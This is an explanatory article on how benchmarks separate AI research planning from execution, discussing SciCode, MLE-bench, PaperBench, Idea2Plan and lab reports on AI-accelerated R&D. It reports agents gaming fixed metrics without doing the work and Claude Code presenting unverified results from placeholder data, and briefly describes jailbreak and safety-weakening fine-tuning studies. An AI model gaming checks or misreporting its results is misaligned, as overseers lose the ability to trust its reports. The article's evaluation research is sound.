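# Evaluating AI research planning separately from research execution

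## Research plans, their execution, and why one score mixes them

Evaluations of AI research planning measure how well a language model can work out what a research project should do. Research execution is carrying out the work once that has been decided. Most studies of planning or execution use machine learning projects, because an agent (a language model with software that lets it act on a computer) can run the whole experiment on the computer. The usual test gives the agent a problem, lets it work for some hours and marks the final product with a single score. A low score may come from a bad plan, bad coding or both, and the score alone doesn't show which.

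Researchers distinguished planning from execution in their own work before AI agents could do much of it. In Epoch AI's 2024 *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, one researcher distinguished thinking about what to do in an area from the "raw execution work" that follows.

### From a goal to a finished experiment

Suppose a company uses a small classifier, a model that assigns each customer message to one of twenty categories. About a fifth of the labels in the training data are wrong.

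A *research goal* states what a project should find out or achieve, without naming a method. Here the goal is to find out how to keep the classifier accurate despite the wrong labels.

A *research idea* is a short proposal of an approach, not yet worked out into steps. One idea for this project is to retrain the model without the messages on which it made large errors early in training, because those messages are probably mislabeled.

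A *research plan* is a written account of the hypotheses, methods, experiments and measurements that should lead to the goal. The team might plan to take 50,000 messages with labels that staff have checked and corrupt a fifth of the labels at random, so that it knows which ones are wrong. It would train the classifier for three passes through the data, record the error on every message in every pass, remove the fifth of the messages with the highest average error, and train a fresh model on the rest. It would compare that model with one trained on all the messages and another trained after removing a random fifth of them. It would measure accuracy on 5,000 correctly labelled messages that no model had seen, over five repetitions. The random removal is not part of the idea, but a good planner adds it because otherwise the team could not tell whether the choice of messages mattered.

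In *Idea2Plan*, Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) call this step from an idea to a concrete, testable plan "research planning". Their plans have sections for the introduction, the key literature, the methods, the first experiments, and resources, compliance and ethics. They point out that one idea can lead to several equally sound plans. A second team could corrupt the labels more realistically, by swapping categories that people actually confuse, and its plan would be no worse.

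*Decomposition* means dividing a project into parts that people or agents can work on and check separately. The message project divides into preparing the data, training the comparison models, recording errors and filtering, retraining, and analysing the results. Some parts have an obvious check. For example, exactly 10,000 labels should differ after the corruption, and the team knows which ones, so it can count how many the filter caught.

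*Execution* is the remaining work of writing the code, running the experiments and reporting the results. The *planner* is the person or model that writes the plan, and the *executor* is the person or agent that carries it out. One agent can be both. Some systems separate the roles by design. In *Iteris* (2026), a system for computational mathematics, a plan agent chooses which execution agents to call, and an execution agent works within its assigned scope and makes no decisions about the project as a whole.

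The plan rarely stays the same after the first results. Suppose the filter catches almost none of the wrong labels. Somebody then has to decide whether to look for a bug, remove more messages or drop the idea, which is a planning decision made during execution. A test that treats the plan as finished before the work starts doesn't measure these decisions.

### Two levels of decomposition

The message project is part of a larger research programme. The company wants a cheap, reliable sorting system, and somebody decided that this called for work on wrong labels, on categories that appear after training, and on a smaller model. That decision decomposed the programme into tasks. The wrong-label task was then decomposed into steps such as data preparation, training and filtering. A mistake at the programme level produces a well-run experiment that nobody needed, while a mistake at the task level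 leaves the experiment unable to answer its question.

An agent may receive either decomposition, both, or neither. If the company gives the agent the wrong-label task and the list of steps, it has both, and the remaining work is mostly coding. If the company gives it only the task, the agent must find the steps. An agent told only to improve the sorting of messages has neither, and must first decide to work on wrong labels. An agent can also have the steps without the task. This happens whenever a system follows a fixed routine (propose, code, run, write up) on topics of its own choosing, because the routine supplies the steps, at least in outline, and the system picks the task.

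*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes a common division of work, in which the researcher chooses the questions and judges the output while agents decide the concrete steps in between. In one of its examples, a researcher asks for a survey of recent methods for adapting a model efficiently, a reimplementation of the three most promising, and a comparison table. The agents plan the search, write and debug the code, and run the experiments over several hours, while the researcher inspects the work at checkpoints. A good result would be evidence about the agents' task-level planning and coding, but it would provide very little evidence about whether they could have chosen the question.

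Dividing a research programme into tasks is hard to standardise. Economists who study automation usually rely on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US jobs and the tasks in each. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* finds O\*NET's tasks far too broad for tracking the automation of AI research.

### Two agents, one score

Suppose the classifier reaches 80% accuracy when trained on all the messages, including those with wrong labels, and the filtering plan above would raise this to 88% if coded correctly. Agent A writes that plan, but its program has a bug. In one of the three passes, it shuffles the messages but not the list where it records errors, so a third of the records belong to the wrong messages. As a result, the filter removes many good messages and keeps many bad ones, and accuracy is 83%.

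Agent B plans only to stop training a little earlier, which gives the model less time to memorise the wrong labels. This is a poor plan because it leaves every wrong label in place. But agent B codes it without errors and also reaches 83%.

| | Accuracy with no remedy | Gain from the plan with correct code | Loss from coding errors | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 8 | 5 | 83 |
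| Agent B | 80 | 3 | 0 | 83 |

The final score is *S* = *b* + *p* − *e*, where *b* is the starting accuracy, *p* is the gain that the plan would bring with correct code, and *e* is the loss from execution. An evaluator who sees only the first and last columns knows that *p* − *e* = 3, but many pairs of values fit, such as 8 and 5, 3 and 0, or 4 and 1. The agents still need different remedies, since agent A needs to check its error records and more careful coding would not help agent B.

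Holding either the plan or the execution fixed separates their effects. If one careful engineer codes both plans, the results are 88% and 83%, and the difference comes from the plans. If both agents receive the filtering plan and work as they did before, agent A stays at 83% and agent B reaches 88%, and the difference comes from the execution. *ADRA-Bank* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search the academic literature, similarly supplies the correct plan to the retrieval stage so that planning errors cannot carry over into it.

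The equation oversimplifies by treating *p* as a property of the plan alone, when it also depends on the executor. A strong executor may notice a flaw in the plan and quietly repair it. A plan that calls for five hundred training runs is good only for an executor with enough computers to do them.

Some faults don't affect the score. If agent A had left out the comparison with random removal, its accuracy would still be 83%, but the company would have learned less about why.

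Some real results resemble the invented case. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 36 long tasks in June and July 2026, three times each. Every task gave the agent a working but deliberately weak piece of code or model to improve, and an automatic checker scored the result from 0 to 1. All the models ran in the same *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro had nearly the same average score (0.663 and 0.652). But GPT-5.5 was better at turning its changes into code that ran correctly (0.958 against 0.889), while Gemini-3.1-Pro was better at keeping its gains and recovering when a change made things worse (0.920 against 0.858).

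The study also measures the quality of the directions an agent pursues. On this measure, called Solution Framing, the two models both scored 0.555. The tie is weaker evidence about planning than it looks, because Li and colleagues compute the measure from the best checker score reached so far at each stage of a run. A good direction therefore earns credit only once working code has implemented it, so Agent A would score badly. The study shows convincingly that similar totals can hide different profiles, but its framing score still mixes the quality of the plan with the quality of the coding.

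Any score also depends on the scaffold. When Li and colleagues moved GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code from the shared scaffold to ones built for those models, results varied less from run to run, but the best runs hardly changed.

### Why the difference matters

How far AI systems can speed up AI research depends on which parts of it they can do. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's Claude models can already match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but still have large gaps in judgement when choosing goals.

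The clearest evidence for execution comes from a test in which Claude must make code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. People set the goal and the metric in advance. Claude Opus 4 reached about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. It also warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

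A research plan falls between choosing a goal and running a well-specified experiment, and the general contrast between those two leaves its place unclear. Anthropic claims that in engineering, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. Its evidence for research is narrower. It consists of a test of whether Claude picks a better next step than a researcher did, and a project in which agents designed their own experiments on a problem that people had chosen.

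Planning comes between choosing a goal and running experiments, and it could limit how much automation speeds up research. Anthropic considers the objection that choosing problems matters most, and replies that most progress in AI is incremental, so faster execution would compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste. In the 2024 interviews, nearly all the researchers also expected that automating engineering would be enough for a substantial acceleration. But someone has to specify all those experiments. If people must write each plan, their time limits how many experiments are worth running. Agents that can write sound plans from a goal would remove that limit, and the choice of goals would become the constraint.

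All this is a developer's account of its own models, and it rests largely on internal data, some of which Claude itself judged. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing regular figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the main figure, which is that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. On the scale Anthropic used, Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The next grade requires the system to identify the problem and decide what work it needs, and Anthropic found no area of its research that had reached that grade.

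METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent eleven weeks on the only close outside assessment of how AI accelerates research and development at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remain in control and that much of the acceleration comes from their use of AI as a research assistant. Readers can check little of METR's reasoning because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Public tests that anyone can repeat would help, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judges existing benchmarks insufficient for measuring the automation of AI research in *When AI Builds AI*.

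### Ways of telling them apart

A test of planning needs a standard for a good plan, often a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria for marking a plan or a paper. For example, one research idea in the benchmark by Huang and colleagues is to test whether a model's answers are useful after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. One criterion in the rubric for this idea is that the plan defines a measure of usefulness. Paying experts to mark thousands of plans is too expensive, so the marking is usually done by a *judge model*, a language model that applies the rubric or chooses between two outputs. *Contamination* is a model's prior exposure to the answer, in its training data or through search. A model exposed to the published paper can recall the plan instead of making one, so Huang and colleagues drew their ideas from papers that appeared after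 the models' training data ended.

Each evaluation design measures something different. Marking a written plan against a rubric checks whether it contains what a sound plan for that idea needs. Expert comparison shows which of two plans a specialist would rather pursue. Running plans from different planners through one executor shows whose plans work better when the coding stays the same, and giving one agent more or less of a plan shows how much it gains when someone else does the planning. Scoring the decisions inside a run checks whether the agent chose well given the information it had at the time. An open goal, which states what somebody wants and leaves the method and steps to the agent, tests whether the agent can work out what needs to be done.

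## Why most machine learning research benchmarks supply the decomposition

Anyone who builds a benchmark does part of the planning by deciding what each task is before an agent sees it. The amount of planning they do varies considerably, and five benchmarks cover most of the range.

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) turns scripts that scientists use in their own research into coding problems. The problems come from mathematics and natural science, not machine learning, but SciCode is the clearest case of experts supplying the steps. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) repackages 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. METR's RE-Bench has seven research-engineering tasks in which, according to *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), the agent tries to reduce either a loss (a measure of a model's error)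 or a running time. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has agents replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch, and *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) has them improve on 48 published results.

| | Problem | Metric | Data | Starting code | Method | List of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | Yes | Tests with known answers | Test inputs | Function headers | Partly, in optional notes | Yes, in order |
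| MLE-bench | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| RE-Bench | Yes | Yes, usually as a function the agent can run | Yes, where needed | Yes, a weak solution | No | No |
| PaperBench | Yes, a paper to replicate | Rubric, hidden from the agent | Agent downloads it | No, and the authors' code is off limits | Yes, in the paper | No, but the paper describes the experiments |
| DeltaML-Bench | Yes, a result to beat | Yes, with the published value | Yes | Yes, the paper's own code | The old method, but not the improvement | No |

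All five benchmarks fix the problem and settle in advance what will count as success. Only SciCode also divides the task into steps, though PaperBench comes fairly close because a published paper describes what its authors did. The claim that benchmarks supply the decomposition therefore holds for dividing a research programme into tasks, but mostly not for dividing a task into steps.

Other benchmarks roughly fit this pattern. *FML-bench* (2025) criticises two earlier benchmarks, ML-Dev-Bench for its narrow tasks and fixed starter files, and MLAgentBench for needing a separate evaluator for every task. MLAgentBench also supplies a simple working solution, and Chan and colleagues note that an agent succeeds if it improves on that solution by at least 10%.

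David Owen's interview study for Epoch AI divides research work into engineering, such as writing and debugging code, and everything else, such as choosing which hypotheses to test. The five benchmarks mainly test engineering in this sense. Three of them let the agent make real choices about method, but none lets it choose the research question.

### SciCode's expert-made steps

SciCode has 80 main problems, which its scientists divided into 338 subproblems. The median problem has three subproblems and the longest has fifteen. Tian and colleagues told contributors to divide problems this way because, they explain, scientists often break a complex problem into parts, write fairly independent code for each part and then join the pieces. For each subproblem, the model receives a description of one function, including its inputs and outputs, and the code for the earlier subproblems. It solves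 the main problem only if its code passes the tests for every subproblem.

An evaluator can also give the model background notes, in which the scientists explain the theory and formulas behind a step. In the standard set-up, the model gets no notes and has to build on its own earlier code, including any mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ten models that Tian and colleagues tested in 2024, solved 26.0% of the subproblems this way but only 4.6% of the main problems (three out of 65). With the notes, it solved 35.4% of the subproblems and 12.3% of the main problems.

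The drop from 26.0% to 4.6% is poor evidence that the model can't plan a whole problem, because experts had already divided the problem into steps. If each step succeeded 26% of the time, independently of the others, three steps in a row would all succeed in only 1.8% of cases, so compounding errors are enough to produce a gap of this size. The model never has to decompose a problem in Tian and colleagues' set-up, although they write that the main problems require this ability. In their survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also read SciCode as a test of implementation along a workflow that experts supplied.

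Scores have risen a lot since 2024, although faults in the tests hid much of the rise. By July 2026 the strongest models on the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had stalled at around 60% of subproblems. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) checked all 65 test problems and found 263 defects. Of these, 192 caused the tests to reject correct solutions, and they affected 58 of the 64 problems the team could repair. Because one failed step fails the whole problem, a single bad test could mark a model as failing a problem it had solved correctly.

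| Models and tests | Background notes | Subproblems solved (%) | Main problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024, original tests | No | 26.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024, original tests | Yes | 35.4 | 12.3 |
| Twelve models, 2026, original tests | Yes | 45–60 | 9–27 |
| Twelve models, 2026, corrected tests | Yes | 84–98 | 69–92 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, 2026, corrected tests | No | 80–83 | 52–66 |

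The 2024 models took the same faulty tests, so the 4.6% was probably too low as well. Most of the 2026 figures come from single runs, and Hu and colleagues reviewed their own corrections, so small differences between models mean little, but the overall change is far too large for these problems to matter. When given the steps and the notes, the best current models can do nearly all of the coding.

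Without the notes, the three models still score 20 to 36 points lower on main problems. This comparison is the closest SciCode comes to testing a planning skill, because the notes often contain the derivation that a step needs. In one problem, about an array of tiny particles held in place by light, the three models without notes wrote three inconsistent expressions for the system's energy. One left out the stiffness of the light trap, another doubled it, and the third left out a shift in frequency. In another problem, the needed information was already in the prompt, which stated an unusual set of equations, but all three models silently replaced them with the textbook version. The notes helped there mainly by repeating the equations where the model needed them.

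### Tasks with a fixed metric and a free method

An agent in MLE-bench receives a Kaggle competition's description, data and metric, and has up to 24 hours on one GPU to produce a file of predictions by any method it chooses. Chan and colleagues compare its score with those of the competition's human entrants and award medals using Kaggle's usual thresholds. The agent can use a server to check the file's format, but not to see how well its predictions score.

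Planning affects the result, but so does execution. Chan and colleagues found in 2024 that agents often failed to submit a valid file, which is a failure of execution. The agents also failed to account for limits on time and computing, for example when they started jobs that overloaded the machine, and this is at least partly a failure of planning. Both kinds of failure lower the same medal rate. The best combination, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of competitions.

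The scaffold can also do some of the planning. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, which searches through many candidate solutions and keeps prompting the model to improve them. With two general-purpose scaffolds, it won medals in 4.4% and 0.8%. Moukpe and colleagues report a similar gap on DeltaML-Bench. On the same tasks, with four six-hour runs each, GPT-5 succeeded in 9.4% of runs with a standard scaffold and 33.9% with one that explores a tree of solutions and backtracks from bad ones. These differences make it hard to read the scores as a measure of a model's own planning.

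Starace and colleagues point out that on most RE-Bench tasks, the agent can use the scoring function while it works. It may therefore find a good method by trying twenty and scoring each one, without predicting which would work. This is a useful way to do research when attempts are cheap, but it is a different skill from writing a sound plan before spending the money.

### PaperBench's hidden rubric

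A benchmark can contain a detailed decomposition without showing it to the agent. For each paper in PaperBench, Starace and colleagues worked with one of the paper's authors on a tree-shaped rubric. The top item is replicating the paper's main contributions. The team divided this into individual results, then kept dividing those until an expert could check each item in less than 15 minutes. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 of these final items. Each one passes or fails, and the score of every higher item is a weighted average of the items below it. The score of the top item is the agent's result.

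The agent gets only the paper and some clarifications from its authors, and must infer what to replicate. It writes all the code itself, and a fresh machine runs that code before a judge model grades it. Although the paper supplies the method, the agent still has to plan the order of the work and decide which experiments to spend time on.

PaperBench's rubric checks whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper. These checks help locate a failure within the execution, but none of them grades the agent's plan. Starace and colleagues learned about planning by reading logs. Every agent they tested in early 2025 failed to work out how best to use its limited time, and the models readily wrote multi-step plans but didn't carry them out. The best agent in the main experiment, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, but the score doesn't show which of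 these problems held it back.

### Why benchmark builders fix the task and the metric

Benchmark builders state some of their reasons, and others are inferred from their design choices. These reasons are a much better explanation for fixing the question and the metric than for fixing the steps.

Automatic scoring needs a known answer or an agreed metric. Chan and colleagues excluded competitions whose grading they couldn't reproduce, and Moukpe and colleagues accepted only papers with well-defined metrics. Hu and colleagues, who repaired the SciCode benchmark, classed 177 of its defects as scientific. In the largest group, 77 defects, the problem left a convention open but the test accepted only one. The repairs made the tests fairer but left the model fewer decisions. One problem involves splitting a matrix into two factors, and two correct answers differ only in a few signs, so Hu and colleagues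 told the model which signs to use. They had to drop another problem because its description didn't determine a unique answer.

PaperBench is a counterexample, since its judge model marks thousands of varied items without any single metric. On attempts that people had already marked, the judge reached an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the judge still compares the work with an existing paper, which a project that nobody has done yet doesn't have, and each rubric took several weeks to make. A fixed metric isn't fully safe either, because an agent can raise the number without doing the work. Moukpe and colleagues detected this kind of cheating at rates as high as 47.9% with the standard scaffold, and not at all with the tree-searching one.

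Another stated reason is that comparing agents with people requires equal tasks and similar budgets. Chan and colleagues name comparison with human performance as one of their two main design choices, and Starace and colleagues gave their eight human participants instructions as close as possible to the agents'. Zhang and colleagues report that 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts for RE-Bench.

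Fixing the task has not made these comparisons equal, though. People often had weeks or months for a Kaggle competition, while the agents had a day and more recent tools. PaperBench's participants worked part-time for up to four weeks and could use ChatGPT. RE-Bench's human result for 32 hours is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, which may be quite different from what one expert would achieve in 32 hours. A fair comparison also doesn't require a metric. An evaluator could give people and agents the same vague goal and a week to work on it, but the results would be hard to judge, so this reason partly depends on the need for automatic scoring.

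Long projects take a lot of compute and money to repeat. These demands are documented, but the idea that they lead benchmarks to supply the decomposition is mostly an inference. One pass through MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU hours, and Chan and colleagues ran most of their experiments three times. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues estimate $8,000 in model fees for one pass with o1, plus about $66 per paper for grading. Moukpe and colleagues discarded any paper whose training would take more than 24 hours. An open project would presumably take more compute and money, since the agent might pursue several directions before one worked.

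Open questions don't have to be expensive to test, though. Many questions about small models need only minutes of training. Agents in 2024 and 2025 also often didn't make full use of the time they had. Two of the three scaffolds on MLE-bench tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, and o1's score on PaperBench mostly stopped rising after the first hour. So while cost explains why there are few month-long benchmarks, it doesn't explain why the short ones set the question in advance.

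Varied plans make scores noisy. This is an inference as well, but statistics gives it a clear form. Let *S* be an agent's score in one run. Its variance, which measures how widely the scores spread, has two parts:

Var(*S*) = average of Var(*S* | plan) + Var(average *S* | plan)

The variance in an agent's scores has two parts, the variance among runs that follow the same plan and the variance between the average scores of different plans. Suppose the first is 16 and the second is 36, for a total of 52. If the evaluator supplies the plan, only the 16 remains, and about a third as many runs give an equally precise average. Real scores vary a lot between runs. On MLE-bench, o1-preview's chance of winning at least one medal in a competition rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight.

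However, a test of planning should measure part of the 36. Some of it is luck if the same agent picks a good plan in one run and a bad one in another. But if one agent regularly picks better plans than another, an evaluator who supplies the plan removes that difference. More runs would average out the luck and keep the difference, but they would cost more.

Papers and competitions also come with the research problem already broken down. To choose their benchmark tasks, Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions. Moukpe and colleagues used Papers With Code, which linked papers to their code, data and results. They found about 380 candidates through those links and kept 48. It is reasonable to guess that this convenience shaped the design of the benchmarks.

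Benchmark builders can, however, remove part of what a paper supplies. According to Zhang and colleagues, ResearchGym gives agents a paper's code with the new method removed. FIRE-Bench has agents rediscover a known finding without the original code or conclusions, and the NanoGPT speedrun benchmark varies how much of a known improvement it reveals. These designs leave some or all of the method for the agent to work out. They cannot leave the choice of research question to the agent, because researchers made that choice before writing the paper.

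None of these reasons requires a list of steps. Tian and colleagues give a separate reason for SciCode's steps: they allow a more detailed evaluation, with credit for the parts a model gets right. PaperBench gets the same benefit from a grading tree that the agent never sees, so partial credit doesn't require showing the agent the steps either.

### Delegated work

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that supplying a clear task is realistic because much real work is assigned that way. A senior researcher tells a junior colleague which result to reproduce, and a company gives an engineer a dataset and a metric to improve. People already delegate to AI agents in the same way.

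This reply is good for engineering. Nearly all of Owen's interviewees expected that automating engineering would be enough to speed up the field, and if so, engineering is worth measuring by itself. SciCode, which supplies the steps, isolates execution well now that its tests work.

The reply is weaker as a defence of broader conclusions. Chan and colleagues concede that they selected competitions with clear problem statements, clean data and clear metrics, whereas real AI research may lack even a clear problem statement, and finding the data and the metric is part of the job. A high score is good evidence that an agent can take over a well-defined modelling task, but hardly any evidence that it could have written the assignment. The benchmarks also keep the assignment fixed, whereas at work a junior colleague whose first results show that the assignment made no sense can usually go back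 to the senior one, who can change it.

### The claims that existing benchmarks support

Zhang and colleagues sort evaluations of automated research by the strongest claim each core design can support. Their survey covers much more than machine learning experiments, including literature reviews, research ideas and peer review.

| Level | What a good result can show | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The output looks plausible | |
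| 2 | The output is correct by the task's own checks | MLE-bench and most others |
| 3 | The agent's steps or decisions hold up against set criteria | BLADE, MLR-Bench, the end-to-end part of AstaBench |
| 4 | The result relates to the performance, judgements or needs of real people | RE-Bench, and Scideator, a tool for developing ideas |
| 5 | The work advances a scientific field | None so far |

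Most of the works the survey classifies are at level 2, as one would expect for tasks with a fixed boundary and a fixed check. The survey is selective, and it describes the levels as a guide to interpretation, not a validated scale. A higher level also doesn't mean a better test of planning. For example, RE-Bench is at level 4 because it compares agents with experts under controlled conditions, and it would be there even if every task came with a list of steps.

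Level 3 bears most directly on planning because it requires checking evidence of how the agent worked against criteria. Keeping the logs isn't enough. BLADE, for example, compares an agent's choice of variables, data transformations and statistical models with the choices that experts consider defensible. Its main finding was that an analysis can run without errors and still cover few of the combinations the experts had in mind. Testing the code alone would have missed this.

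MLR-Bench leaves more of the work open. It uses 201 open research questions from academic workshops, although its experiments and complete projects mainly use ten of them. When the coding agent Claude Code worked on ten tasks, it reported unverified results from synthetic or placeholder data in eight. If an agent never really runs the experiment it chose, the evaluator can't learn from the results whether the choice was good, even if it was sensible.

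## Grading a plan against a rubric drawn from a published paper

An evaluator can mark a plan before anyone carries it out, so bad coding cannot affect the score. But a standard for what the plan should contain is hard to find. Published papers are a plentiful source, since each one describes a project that reviewers thought sound. Huang and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Michigan used papers to build Idea2Plan, a benchmark they released in October 2025 and later revised. A model receives the research idea behind a paper and writes a plan for it. The plan's score depends on how many elements of the paper's own plan it includes.

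The idea already names an approach, so the benchmark tests only how well a model breaks a task into parts. A model can score well even if it would never have thought of the idea.

### Turning a paper into questions

The benchmark uses 200 papers that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, selected as Spotlights or Orals in 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini model prepares each paper in three steps.

It first rewrites the abstract as a research idea in the first person, leaving out the results and the paper's names for its methods. The ideas are short. One, at 63 words, is to find the few harmless-looking examples in a dataset that most weaken a model's safety training, then fine-tune models on only those examples.

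Next, o4-mini reads the whole paper and writes a *reference plan*, the plan that the research appears to have followed. This plan has the same five sections as the models' plans. It may include only what is in the paper, and it describes the work in the future tense.

Finally, o4-mini turns the reference plan into a rubric of yes/no questions. Its instructions are not to require any term that appears in the plan but not in the idea. Datasets and models appear only as examples in brackets, and "similar work" on the same topic also satisfies a question about a cited paper.

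The model under test gets the idea and the section headings, and writes its own plan. A judge model, again o4-mini, then grades the plan one rubric section at a time, although it may look for evidence anywhere in the plan. For each criterion, it should answer yes only if the plan meets it explicitly, and no if the plan is vague or only implies it.

### One score worked by hand

The fullest example Huang and colleagues give comes from a 2025 paper by Nikolic and colleagues on the "jailbreak tax", the accuracy a model loses when a jailbreak gets it to answer. Judging the quality of a harmful answer takes expertise, so the project uses harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. The researchers make a model refuse these questions, jailbreak it, and compare its accuracy with that of a model that never refused.

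GPT-5 wrote a plan for this project given only the idea. The marks below come from strict grading by hand, not from the judge model, and another reader could dispute several of them.

| Section | Criteria | Criteria met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 16 | 13 | 81.3% |
| Key literature | 13 | 3 | 23.1% |
| Methods | 14 | 9 | 64.3% |
| Initial experimental design | 7 | 6 | 85.7% |
| Resources, compliance and ethics | 7 | 7 | 100% |

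The score for the paper is the plain average of the five shares:

(81.3 + 23.1 + 64.3 + 85.7 + 100) / 5 = 70.9%

The model's overall score is the average of its scores on all the papers. If its plan for a second paper scored 55%, its overall score for the two would be about 63%.

In the experimental section, the plan fails one criterion because it doesn't propose testing whether accuracy drops more on harder tasks. In the literature section, it cites work on one type of attack and two of the expected test sets, but misses most of the other topics. A strict judge should also reject its mention of "various 2023–2024 studies" of a jailbreak tax, because it doesn't name any of them.

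Averaging by section gives every section the same weight, however many criteria it has. Here, a criterion in the resources section is worth 2.9 points and one in the methods section is worth 1.4. A plan therefore gains about twice as many points by promising to check the data licences as by defining a measure of the accuracy lost, even though the project could not answer its research question without that measure.

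### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Huang and colleagues tested eight models in 2025, each in three set-ups. The first was a simple prompt, with one line asking for a detailed plan followed by the section headings. The second was a fuller prompt that added instructions and an example plan. The third was an agent that could run up to five searches for papers and read summaries of up to five papers. Each model wrote three plans per idea in each set-up, and the table gives average scores for six of the eight models.

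| Model | One-line prompt (%) | Prompt with example (%) | Search agent (%) | Literature, one-line prompt (%) | Methods, one-line prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 61.9 | 47.7 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 56.7 | 59.5 | 61.1 | 38.1 | 65.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.7 | 50.2 | 49.6 | 29.1 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.7 | 37.8 | 35.0 | 27.1 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.9 | 40.8 | 47.4 | 22.4 | 34.2 |
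| Phi-4 | 19.3 | 23.2 | 18.6 | 5.6 | 20.2 |

Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the search agent did not beat the simpler prompts holds for GPT-5 but not for GPT-4.1, whose score rose from 34.9% to 47.4% with the agent. Some of this rise probably came from better instructions, because the agent also saw an example plan. But the agent still scored 6.6 points higher than the prompt that included the example. Search seems to have helped only the model that knew less of the literature.

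The literature section was the weakest for all six models with the one-line prompt, and search could make it worse. For one idea about using predictions to allocate welfare, the reference plan cites a 2015 economics paper called *Prediction Policy Problems*. GPT-5 named that paper's line of work from memory. When run as a search agent, GPT-5 looked for the paper by title and author, but it got back only papers from 2016 onwards and cited less relevant ones. Huang and colleagues blame the search engine's bias towards recent work. The tool also searched only arXiv, a preprint site where an economics journal article may not appear.

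They then gave models up to three relevant papers, which another model had picked from the original paper's reference list. Overall scores rose by only 0.2 to 3.5 points, and GPT-5's literature score fell from 46.0% to 42.1%, so bad search results cannot be the whole explanation.

A later revision adds GPT-5.5 and a new set of 100 Spotlight and Oral papers from ICML 2026. GPT-5.5 ran both on its own and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a better tool for finding papers. The last row of the next table is intended as an upper bound, because o4-mini had access to the original paper when it wrote its plan.

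| ICML 2026 papers | Introduction (%) | Literature (%) | Methods (%) | Experiments (%) | Resources and ethics (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9 | 17.5 | 81.5 | 67.3 | 59.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, with paper search | 92.5 | 40.5 | 91.8 | 80.5 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| o4-mini, shown the paper | 95.9 | 89.4 | 98.7 | 93.5 | 51.7 | 85.8 |

GPT-5.5 alone has the same overall score as GPT-5 had a year earlier, but the papers and rubrics are different, so the match can't be used to measure progress. The last two rows make a more useful comparison. They differ by 10.7 points overall, 9.8 of which come from the literature section. In the other sections, GPT-5.5 with search scores slightly lower on three and much higher on resources and ethics.

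That lead also means the upper bound isn't a true maximum. A model that had read the paper scored 51.7% on resources and ethics, less than GPT-5.5 scored without reading it. Huang and colleagues dropped this section from the plans for 46 articles from the journal *Nature Mental Health*, and the upper bound on those articles was 98.4%. GPT-5 scored 71.0% on them with the one-line prompt, and literature was again its weakest section.

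### How well the safeguards work

Using papers newer than the models' training data protects well against contamination, but only for a time. GPT-5.5's training data runs to December 2025 and may include the ICML 2025 papers, so a fair test required the new set. Every later model will also need papers newer than its training data.

Search can also reveal the answer. In small trials, a search engine could find the original paper when given the idea as a query. The search tool therefore hides the paper, everything that cites it, and everything published after January 30, 2025, the conference's submission deadline. An early version of the same work under another title could still get through, though it would probably describe less of the project.

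The rubric can also favor long plans, because it credits every element a plan mentions and deducts nothing for padding. When Huang and colleagues asked for short plans, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini still came first, and with less text than the other models. When they allowed longer plans, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored higher than before, but GPT-5 stayed ahead. Length therefore raises scores but doesn't explain which model ranks first. Planners still have an incentive to pad. A plan that lists twelve attacks will probably meet more criteria than one that picks the best four and explains why, even if the team could never run all twelve.

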